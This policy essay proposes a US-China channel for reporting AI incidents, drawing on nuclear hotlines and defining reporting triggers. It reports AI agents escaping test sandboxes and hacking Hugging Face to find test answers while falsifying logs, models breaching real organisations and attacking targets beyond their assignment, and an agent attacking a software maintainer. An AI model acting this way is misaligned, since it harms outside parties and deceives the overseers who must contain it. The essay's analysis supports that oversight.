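The nuclear and health regimes rely on a central body, whereas the United States and China are building a direct line, like the links between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes this line as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it has no enforcement or verification. Its usefulness therefore depends on officials choosing to use it. Soviet and American leaders usually used their links, but India did not use its own in 2022, nor did China in 2001 and 2023.

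### The Washington-Moscow link

In 1958, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested to American officials that the American and Soviet leaders have a direct link. The idea made little progress until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 convinced both sides that they needed one (Simon and Simon, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, 2017). The two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

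The agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), is very short. It requires each government to keep its own end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Under an annex, the two sides exchanged four sets of teleprinters each, without payment. Each side writes in its own language, and a radio circuit takes over if the cable fails. The negotiators preferred text to a telephone because they feared hasty remarks and bad interpreting. The link is "for use in time of emergency", but the memorandum sets no other trigger and does not oblige either government to send a message. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement* (1963) quotes the American view at the time that the link should generally be kept for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

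Nobody sent a substantive message until the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, almost four years later. The first, from the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. President Johnson's reply left at 8:57 and arrived two minutes later, according to a notation on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967). The leaders exchanged 20 messages in six days, and the Soviet side began all but one of the exchanges.

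That exception is the closest thing to an incident notification in the correspondence. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. Israel said the attack was a mistake. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and because Egypt was a Soviet ally, Washington wanted Moscow to know what the aircraft were doing. The official papers in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* give times for each step.

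| Washington time | Event | Time since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| About 08:00 | The attack begins, by Israel's account | 0 |
| 08:52 | The ship reports that it is under attack | 52 minutes |
| 09:39 | The fleet commander authorises pilots to use force to protect the ship | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 10:15 | A State Department official telephones the Soviet embassy about the aircraft | 2 hours 15 minutes |
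| 10:40 | The fleet recalls the aircraft | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 11:24 | Johnson's message about the aircraft reaches Moscow | 3 hours 24 minutes |
| 12:23 | Kosygin's reply reaches Washington | 4 hours 23 minutes |

The ordinary telephone call arrived more than an hour before the hot line message, but it reached only an embassy, and Simon and Simon conclude that Kosygin first heard of the attack over the hot line. The hot line message took seven minutes to transmit. Nearly all the rest of the delay came before Washington sent it. In most of the nuclear and health cases, too, the delay came mainly before the message was sent.

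Johnson's message was out of date when it arrived, because the fleet had recalled the aircraft 44 minutes earlier. It was also less than candid. Johnson wrote that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight, and the embassy had heard the same at 10:15, when the pilots had orders that allowed them to destroy attacking forces. If what the armed forces knew counts as the state's knowledge, as it did for Iran over flight 752, the assurance was misleading, at least at 10:15, though Johnson may well not have known the wording of the orders. The exchange still served its purpose. Kosygin passed the news to President Nasser of Egypt and told Johnson so within the hour, and Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow remarked that preventing such misreadings was one reason the link existed.

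Secretary of State Dean Rusk soon overstated the hot line's role in the episode. He told senators that it had carried a first warning while Washington suspected Egypt, and then a correction naming Israel (Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*). According to the documents, the early warning went by telephone, and the only hot-line message about the attack already named Israel.

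The line worked less well for bargaining. Neither side used it during more than three weeks of mounting crisis before the war. On 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten action "including military" unless Israel stopped, and the two sides exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. A Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to sound out an American official on how Washington would react to intervention, but they met too late for his report to matter. Simon and Simon conclude that a very fast line can deprive leaders of information they would have received through slower channels. An AI incident could pose the same problem, since heads of government may start writing to each other while the engineers who understand the incident are still reading logs.

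### From an emergency line to a duty to report

Four years after the Six-Day War the two governments agreed on what they had to report. The delegations to their arms talks had set up one working group on accidents and another on the link itself, as FAS's *Hotline* recounts, and both produced agreements in September 1971. The agreement on the link added two satellite circuits. The one on accidents, formally the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, created several duties:

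- to notify the other side immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war, and to try to make the weapon harmless
- to notify it immediately if warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, where this could create the same risk
- to announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond national territory in the direction of the other side.

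The parties were to send urgent messages mainly over the hot line. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may inform the other or ask it for information. The 1986 nuclear convention is weaker on requests for information, because a state has to answer questions only once it has started reporting.

Neither government is publicly known to have sent an accident notice citing the 1971 agreement, though there were occasions when one might have. On 9 November 1979, a training tape caused American warning computers to display a large Soviet missile attack. Officers found the error within minutes, and Moscow apparently learned of it from the press. Five days later, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger. The agreement arguably did not cover the case, since there were no objects to detect. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system made a similar mistake, which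 became public only in the 1990s. By contrast, when an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, off Bermuda in October 1986, the Soviet leadership told Washington the next day. The treaty was hardly the only reason, since the Chernobyl disaster had happened five months earlier and a summit was a week away.

In September 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following spring, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Duty officers at the centres send each other fixed-format notices, at first of missile launches and later of the movements and inspections that arms control treaties required. The centres do not manage crises. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile test. By early 2023 the two countries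 had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty alone.

This traffic has continued even when relations were very bad. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 but said it would keep announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and both governments confirmed that Russia had notified Washington through the centres shortly beforehand, about 30 minutes before, according to the Kremlin. The centres have also carried messages about computer attacks since a 2013 agreement. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, a complaint about Russia's conduct rather than a report on American conduct.

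### India's missile in Pakistan

At 18:43 Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defences detected a fast object over India. It turned towards Pakistan, crossed about 124 kilometres of the country and crashed near Mian Channu seven minutes after detection. The object was a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile without a warhead, and nobody died in the crash.

India said nothing that day or the next. On the evening of 10 March, a Pakistani military spokesman described the flight at a press conference, and Pakistan's foreign ministry summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad. India's defence ministry admitted the launch in a short press statement on 11 March, about two days after it happened. The ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced an inquiry. It did not name the type of missile or explain the delay.

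The Indian and Pakistani armies had a telephone line between their directors of military operations, and their staffs normally spoke on it every week. Bloomberg reported that India did not use the line to warn Pakistan about the missile, and that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar one in return before deciding that something looked wrong with the Indian launch. The report relied on unnamed officials, but if it is correct, a one-minute call would have removed the most dangerous misunderstanding of the episode.

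Three features of the written agreements made India's silence easier to defend. In 2005 the two countries had agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and the launch was not a test. Their 2007 agreement on accidents with nuclear weapons requires immediate notification if an accident risks fallout across the border or nuclear war, but the missile carried no nuclear weapon. The governments had extended the 2007 agreement for five years, to February 2022, and it is unclear whether they had renewed it by 9 March. AI systems change faster than missiles, so a channel for AI incidents that lists particular technologies will fail to cover new incidents sooner.

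In August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers after the inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures. The ministry's first statement, in March, was therefore at least incomplete. It may also have been misleading, but how much the ministry knew at the time is not public.

### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in a policy newsletter, lists four failures. Calls went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China left the defence line unused when Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited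 Taiwan in August 2022, and during the balloon affair of early 2023. Even when both sides are willing to talk, a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice. That is enough for arranging meetings but too slow for emergencies, since a missile crosses a border in minutes and a computer intrusion can be over in an afternoon.

Notification failed twice in the balloon affair. A Chinese surveillance balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023. China gave no public account of it until 3 February, the day after the Pentagon disclosed it, and then described it as a civilian weather craft that had blown off course. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said the shootdown had not created a proper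 atmosphere for talks. Refusing made some sense for Beijing, since taking the call might have looked like accepting the American action. But it left the line unavailable for the kind of event that gave each side most to explain.

China's refusals fit its wider practice of cutting contact to show displeasure. The US and Chinese navies have discussed safety at sea since the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, but Beijing stopped those talks after the Pelosi visit. They resumed 20 months later, in April 2024, and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two countries' ships and aircraft kept encountering each other while the talks were suspended.

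Less is known about the cyber line. When Xi visited Washington in September 2015, he and President Obama agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious activity online, hold ministerial meetings on cybercrime and open a hotline for requests that ran into difficulty. The hotline began operating in August 2016. At a successor meeting in October 2017, both sides promised to keep using it, but no further round followed. There is no public record of either government using the line in a serious incident. The most prominent promise of 2015, that neither government would steal commercial secrets by computer, did not last. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now researches AI policy, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that it was unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge the intent behind an intrusion. Intent will be at least as hard to establish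 in AI incidents.

Rush Doshi, who led the American side of the AI talks with China under President Biden, said in Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* that a hotline has some value but that the fundamental question is whether the Chinese will use it, which historically they have not. His criticism is fair given the record. But the two AI systems most likely to stray into the other country's networks may not both be Chinese, and an American government might also prefer silence after an embarrassing accident, as the 1979 false alarm suggests.

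### Does a line work only if officials use it regularly?

Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argued that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. In *Ahead of Beijing*, an earlier commentary from the institute, Kelly and Beall make a related point about unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, where participants tested ideas and built the relationships that serious dialogue depends on. On this view, a line kept for emergencies will fail in one, because nobody knows who is at the other end or what their messages normally look like. In 1963, the United States took nearly the opposite position.

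The risk reduction centres are good evidence for the institute, because their officers had years of practice with routine messages before anyone needed them to handle an alarming one. The 1963 link is evidence against a strong version of the argument, since it carried no political message for almost four years and then worked at the first attempt. However, its operators sent each other test texts every hour throughout that time, so the staff and equipment were kept in practice even though the leaders were not. Regular testing may be enough for a simple message between two people whose authority is beyond doubt.

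Direct lines have also failed where governments used them regularly. Indian and Pakistani officers spoke every week but did not use their line to discuss the missile. Yet the same two offices jointly announced a ceasefire in February 2021 and arranged the end of four days of fighting in May 2025. The US-China maritime talks had run for more than two decades when Beijing suspended them for 20 months. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing AI dialogue modeled on those talks and argue that such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. The maritime talks met the first two conditions and were still suspended, so the third probably matters most.

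Practice removes the practical obstacles to a notification, but someone still has to make the political decision to send it. The centres avoid this problem by making notification part of a duty officer's job. An officer who has a treaty, a form and a launch time does not need a minister's permission, and withholding a notice would itself be a decision that the other side would notice. The Indian officers in March 2022 had no such arrangement and would have had to seek approval to admit an embarrassing accident to an adversary.

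An AI channel could carry similar routine traffic, such as a daily test message and short notices of minor incidents. Having staff who understand AI would matter just as much. Logogram objects to using existing diplomatic and military lines for AI partly because their operators cannot judge the significance of an incident, and Doshi complained that Beijing had put its foreign ministry in charge of the 2024 AI talks instead of people who knew the technology. Those talks also suggest that some patience is needed. According to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, the United States and China took more than a year to agree on one statement, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

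### What existing bodies do with AI incidents

Several international bodies already handle AI incidents or related matters, but none receives urgent confidential notices of AI incidents from governments the way the IAEA does for nuclear accidents.

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, is in theory the closest existing match to a central body for AI incidents. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has collected incidents from news reports since 2023. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework that lists 29 items for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. Governments could already use this list. But the monitor misses incidents that the press has not reported, and China is not an OECD member.

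The international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, first met in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Members run joint tests and compare methods. They have the technical staff that a foreign ministry lacks, but no duty to report incidents to one another. In late 2025 the network renamed itself to emphasise measurement and evaluation, which moved it further from incident response.

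National cyber response teams do the most practical work. They exchange the addresses of attacking computers, samples of malicious code and details of software flaws, often within hours. Many belong to FIRST, a worldwide association that includes Chinese and American teams. In the invented case of the agent at the port, State B's team could have asked State A's team for help before anyone had established whether an AI system was responsible. These networks depend on politics too. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, a month after the invasion of Ukraine. The networks are also poorly suited to AI incidents that involve no intrusion, such as a model helping someone make a toxin.

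The United Nations has two relevant instruments. The more useful, though less well known, is a directory of national points of contact for computer security incidents, which the UN has kept since May 2024 and more than 100 states have joined. Governments can use it to find whom to call, but it does not oblige them to send a notice. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025. It is a yearly meeting where all governments can discuss rules, and it has no function in an emergency.

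### A two-state line, a group of allies or a central body

The hot line and the risk reduction centres are precedents for AI notifications between two states. For a group of like-minded states, the best model is the European Community's system for radiological emergencies, which its members created in 1987 because they wanted more than the global convention provided. A member must notify the others when it decides on widespread measures to protect its own population from radiation. Outsiders can check this trigger far more easily than the convention's "radiological safety significance". The IAEA and the WHO are the models for a central body.

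| | Two-state line | Like-minded group | Central body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to transmit; the decision takes longer | Minutes to hours | An extra step to check and forward, but the body can ask questions first |
| Trust | Low between rivals, though only one government sees the message | High, since members already share secrets | A neutral recipient, if the main powers accept it |
| Third countries | None, unless one party warns them | Members only | Potentially all |
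| Cost and time to set up | Low; weeks to months after agreement | Moderate; can use existing networks | High; needs a treaty or mandate, a budget and permanent staff |

The case for a two-state line is strongest where one government might mistake the other's accident for an attack. The message then has to reach a particular capital within hours, and both sides may want to keep it secret. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the American proposal of September 2026 covered such events, along with warnings of rogue AI operating anywhere in the world. But if Washington and Beijing both knew that an AI agent was loose in the networks of a hospital system in Brazil, the channel would not require either of them to tell Brazil. Third countries should not have to rely on voluntary warnings like the one Kosygin chose to pass on to Egypt in 1967.

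A group of allies would be easier to build, its members would probably be more candid, and it could grow. The G7's network of police contacts for computer crime began in 1997 with eight countries and now has about 90. But a group without China would not cover one of the two countries where an incident is most likely to start, and Beijing might see the group as an alliance against China. Such a group is better suited to sharing lessons than to preventing a clash between rivals.

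*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) uses a comparison that favours a central body. A missile has one sender and one target, but a disease spreads to countries that had no part in its origin. Software can copy itself across borders more easily than a virus, so if an AI agent spread, many governments would need warning at once. A central body can also politely ask a silent government for information, which a rival cannot. The IAEA asked Japan within two hours of the earthquake there, and the WHO asked China on 1 January 2020.

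Such a body is unlikely soon for political reasons. The 1986 convention took five months to negotiate because the IAEA already existed and had the standing to host it. AI has no equivalent. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, but two months later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The American withdrawal from the WHO is another reason to doubt that the United States would join such a body. Governments may also hesitate to report to one because South Africa faced travel bans after it reported Omicron.

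Direct lines and a central body can be combined more readily than the table suggests, because the nuclear convention lets a state notify its neighbours directly, through the IAEA, or both ways. The two powers could do the same on a small scale by using their line for each other and the UN directory to warn any third country whose systems are at risk. That would require one more sentence in the terms of the channel and no new organisation.

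## Deciding which AI incidents a government must report

Governments need a rule for which incidents to report, whether they notify each other directly or through a central body. Washington and Beijing have published no such rule. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Each of these would need a different trigger for reporting.

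### Three ways to write a trigger

The nuclear convention ties the duty to notify to harm that may cross a border. Officials can use distance and wind to judge that risk for radiation, but not for an AI agent on the internet, which can reach computers abroad as easily as those nearby. Read literally, "may cross a border" would therefore cover almost every incident on a networked computer. If governments had to report only harm already confirmed abroad, most notices would come too late. A developer can see its agent leave a test environment but usually cannot see what the agent did to other people's systems, and the owners of those systems may not know that an AI was involved. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) call this "detection asymmetry" in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They add that developers, who see the danger first, have the least incentive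 to report it.

A short list of questions, like the one in Annex 2 of the health regulations, works better for events that nobody foresaw. But answering the questions takes judgement, and those that use legal terms are especially hard to answer quickly. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, which counts some breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents. An engineer responding to an incident cannot test for such a breach by reading logs.

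A fixed list of event types is the quickest to apply, since an officer only has to check whether the event is on it. The health regulations use such a list for four diseases. But a list misses whatever its drafters did not foresee, as happened with India's stray cruise missile. A list of AI incidents written in 2023 would probably have included deepfakes and biased hiring software but left out AI agents that break into other companies' systems during testing. Gomez and colleagues recommend that governments review the list regularly, as the EU does each year with its list of banned AI practices.

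### What the OECD and outside experts have proposed

Governments could adopt the definitions in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) today. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
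- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI incident is an event that causes harm, and an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly do so. These definitions work well for a public database but badly for deciding when to send urgent messages. Under them, a breach of copyright is an incident, while an AI agent entering a foreign ministry's server and taking nothing is arguably only a hazard.

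Severity grades could narrow down which incidents a government must report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers five: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Two governments could agree to notify each other from "serious hazard" upwards, if they also agreed on what "serious" means. The rest of the OECD framework was designed for a different purpose. It takes its 29 items from 88 found in four existing catalogues, and makes the date of the incident, the country where it happened and the name of the AI system optional. That suits researchers comparing many incidents, but a duty officer would want those facts first.

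Three American analysts suggested narrower triggers to VOA. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An operator can often establish this within hours, without waiting for harm. However, "unauthorised" is ambiguous. It plainly covers the use of stolen passwords, but it might also cover an agent ignoring a website's terms of use, which must happen many times a day. Triolo's trigger also would not cover a chatbot that helped somebody make a toxin, because that involves no unauthorised access.

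Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Serious harm is the easiest trigger to defend to a sceptical minister, because every notice would concern something important. It is also the slowest, because someone has to recognise the harm and trace it to an AI system before the duty to report begins.

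Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says that if an incident affects nuclear command and control, or infrastructure of similar importance, word should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Her distinction matters most to the government that receives a notice, which needs to know whether it is under attack. The sending government would find it harder to use when deciding what to report, because it may not know whether the incident was an accident or an attack.

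### Loss-of-control thresholds

The most detailed proposal comes from Gomez and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the non-profit The Future Society. They drew eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in fields such as health, finance and aviation. Officials would work through the criteria in order, then escalate the incident internationally, send an alert or do nothing.

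Officials first ask whether AI was a causal factor and whether the system is in scope. Three events then lead straight to escalation, even before anyone has confirmed harm. The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) when nobody has confirmed that the stolen copy is contained. The third is loss of control, where the developer "lacks confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system or network of agents. If none of these applies, officials consider related incidents, the severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

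Other texts set the threshold for loss of control much higher. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, counts loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

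The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far apart these thresholds are. Hugging Face, an American company, runs a website where developers worldwide publish and download AI models and data. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers (OpenAI, 2026). Roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Nobody died, so the incident does not meet California's loss-of-control test. OpenAI later switched off the unreleased model involved, so regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has said, extremely costly. California's deception clause might apply, because VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity,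 but officials would still have to agree that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

Under the wording of Gomez and colleagues, whether the incident must be reported depends on when officials ask. On the first day, OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down if it had known where they were, but it did not know, and their standard requires a confirmed ability. A week later, that ability had been confirmed. Theirs is the only one of the three thresholds that clearly covers the incident, provided officials ask early enough.

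### A four-question test

The proposals can be combined into a test of yes-or-no questions that an official could answer in an hour. As in Annex 2, a government would notify if at least two answers are yes.

1. Did an AI system do something its operator had not authorised?
2. Has the incident caused serious physical or economic harm, or could it still do so?
3. Has the incident reached people or computer systems in another country, or could it?
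4. When the developer first learned of the incident, was the system, or a copy of it, still running outside the developer's control?

The first question draws on Triolo's trigger and Sisson's idea of accidents. The second is Chan's standard, and the third comes from the nuclear convention. The fourth is the loss-of-control trigger, tied to a fixed moment. Otherwise, a government could wait until its engineers had contained the incident and then truthfully answer no.

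In the hypothetical case of the agent at the port, the first and third answers are yes, so State A must notify State B, regardless of what the agent took. If an agent gets into another company's server in the same country and then stops, only one answer is yes, and the government does not have to notify other states. If the agent is still out of its developer's control when the developer finds out, two answers are yes, and the government must notify them.

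A few events should lead to a notice without officials first having to count answers to a set of questions, as a single case of smallpox does. The obvious candidate is an AI system entering a network that controls nuclear weapons or the sensors that warn of an attack.

Theft of model weights is harder to include in a reporting requirement. Gomez and colleagues have good reasons for wanting thefts escalated at once, since nobody can recall a copied file. But an American company whose weights were stolen would suspect China, among others, and the US government would be unlikely to report the theft to a government that might have arranged it. Allies or a central body would be better recipients.

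### Applying the test to three incidents of 2026

For the Hugging Face intrusion, the answer to the first question is clearly yes. OpenAI had told its models to find and exploit weaknesses, but only inside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The answers to the other questions depend on terms that nobody has defined.

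The answer to the second question depends on what "serious" means. The agents compromised a platform that many other companies rely on, but no lasting damage to its users has come to light. The answer to the third depends on what "reached" means. OpenAI found that its models had also entered four accounts on four other online services, but did not say which countries these belonged to. If "reached" means that an agent entered a system or account abroad, the answer depends on those four services. If it includes foreigners who use an American platform, the United States would have had to notify almost every government in the world, and Hugging Face's public announcement informed them faster.

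The answer to the fourth question is yes if agents were still active when OpenAI first learned of the intrusion. Washington would then have owed notices to its partners in the regime, including Beijing, even if the agents had touched no Chinese system. If the agents had already stopped, the duty to tell Beijing would depend on how "serious" and "reached" are interpreted. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of the affected services directly, which helps them but does not count as notification between governments. In a separate, simpler case, an OpenAI agent entered a government health-data portal in Australia. The answers to the first and third questions are yes, and the notice goes to Canberra.

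The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July show how officials could disagree about whether an AI's actions were "authorised". *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the models entered three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package that one model created ran on 15 systems. One official could say that the models did what their testers had told them to do and that the mistake was in the set-up, while another could say that nobody had authorised attacks on real organisations. The organisations need the warning either way, so the test should treat operator mistakes and model disobedience alike. The answer to the first question is therefore yes. The answer to the third is also yes, because the package was on a public software library, where programmers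 in any country could have installed it. The notices should go to the countries where the three organisations and the 15 systems are.

In September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found worrying behaviour in a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With some of its safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks took place entirely in simulation, so there were no outside victims. The answer to the first question is yes and the answers to the others are no, so no notice is required. If even one of those runs had reached a real server in another country, Britain would have had to notify that country.

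| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's breaches | UK institute's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action? | Yes | Yes, if a faulty set-up counts | Yes |
| Serious harm? | Depends on "serious" | Depends on "serious" | No |
| Reached another country? | Depends on "reached" | Yes, through the public library | No |
| Out of control when the developer learned? | Yes, if agents were still active | Unclear | No |
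| Result | Notify all partners if the last answer is yes | Notify the countries with affected systems | No notice |

Officials in two neighbouring countries would probably disagree most over what counts as "serious". The United States and China could resolve such disagreements faster by attaching examples to each question, as Annex 2 does, and adding these three incidents with agreed answers.

### Near misses and incidents inside a laboratory

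Other governments would want to know about the UK result, but under the test they would not be told. The same is true of the events that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. The behaviour behind it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Inside the laboratory, each of those events would probably have scored a single yes.

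Some would say that an agent able to break out of one test environment "could" reach any country, which would change the third answer to yes. Governments that accepted this reading would have to report every escape in every laboratory, including those an engineer stopped within a minute. Companies would resist, with some reason. In the Hugging Face case, a notice would also have revealed to Beijing the existence of the main model, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

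A sensible rule is that officials should run the four questions whenever an agent under test reaches the live internet without permission. Anything the developer stops before that point belongs in a slower, less formal exchange. Gomez and colleagues provide for this with an "alert" for cases where harm was narrowly averted and the same fault may exist in other developers' systems. One of their examples is an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, from which security researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes. They note that no binding AI rules require anyone to report near misses, although aviation rules have done so for decades. Two rival governments could reasonably start by exchanging a summary every few months, with company names removed.

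### Military systems

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen summit that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, both sides have in effect already described an incident that governments could be required to report, in which an AI system starts a major military action that no human decided on. Neither has promised to report such an incident, and the word "major" might not cover a drone that fires on a patrol boat.

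Gomez and colleagues' criteria cover every field, but they concede that defence channels would in practice handle incidents in military systems. One of their ten test cases concerned Israel's reported use of AI to pick targets, and they discarded it to show the effect of excluding military incidents. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used for military purposes but covers the same systems when they are used for other purposes. Under a rule like that, a government could avoid giving notice of an incident in a laboratory test by describing the test as defence work.

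A full duty to report military accidents is unrealistic between the United States and China. In 1986 the nuclear-weapon states offered only voluntary notice of weapons accidents, and voluntary notice may be the most that the two governments will accept for military AI. The channel should still cover any AI system that accidentally enters the other country's networks, whoever runs it, because the other government will see the intrusion anyway and will want to know whether it was deliberate.

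### Open-weight models with no responsible operator

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. This breaks the usual chain in which an operator notices a problem and tells its government. It also undermines loss-of-control triggers that depend on the developer. No developer can shut down copies of a model it has published, so from the day of its release, every open-weight model would meet the condition that Gomez and colleagues set. Officials could not use that condition to tell when an incident had happened. The fourth question should therefore refer to whoever was running the system, whether or not they built it.

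Sometimes nobody knows who was responsible for the AI system involved in an incident. Gomez and colleagues describe an AI coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its work. Neither the agent's operator nor its underlying model has been identified. They graded the case as an alert.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, someone in a third country runs it on rented servers in Singapore, and it breaks into an American bank. Bessent's phrase about each country's own models would seem to make China responsible for reporting the attack, which it would know nothing about. The wording should instead put that duty on the country where the system is running, in this case Singapore, because it can order the servers switched off. If the United States discovers the attack first, it should tell Singapore, just as the health regulations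 require governments to report a disease that arrives from abroad.

### Deliberate misuse

Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria. They argue that officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and that the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. On this view, a government should report a criminal's AI-run attack on a foreign hospital just as it would an accident. The four-question test gives the same result, because serious harm and effects abroad are enough to require a report, whatever the answer to the first question.

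The argument fails for a state's own operations. Gomez and colleagues escalate a case in which state-sponsored hackers linked to China used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. No trigger would have made China report it, and if the United States had raised it over the channel, the message would have been a complaint. Claiming to cover espionage in a notification regime would only lead both sides to ignore the text.

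Sisson's distinction is also useful in the notice itself. Calling an intrusion an accident may prevent retaliation, and LaRoche thinks neither side currently knows how to give that reassurance. However, a state that had ordered the attack could use the same excuse. Evidence from a real accident can also look deliberate. The agents at Hugging Face hid their tracks, as a human intruder would have, yet one of the Hugging Face employees who studied the attack concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Supporting that conclusion took weeks of work on both companies' records, and a foreign government would have had only the sender's word in the first hours.

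### The cost of too many notices and the cost of a missed one

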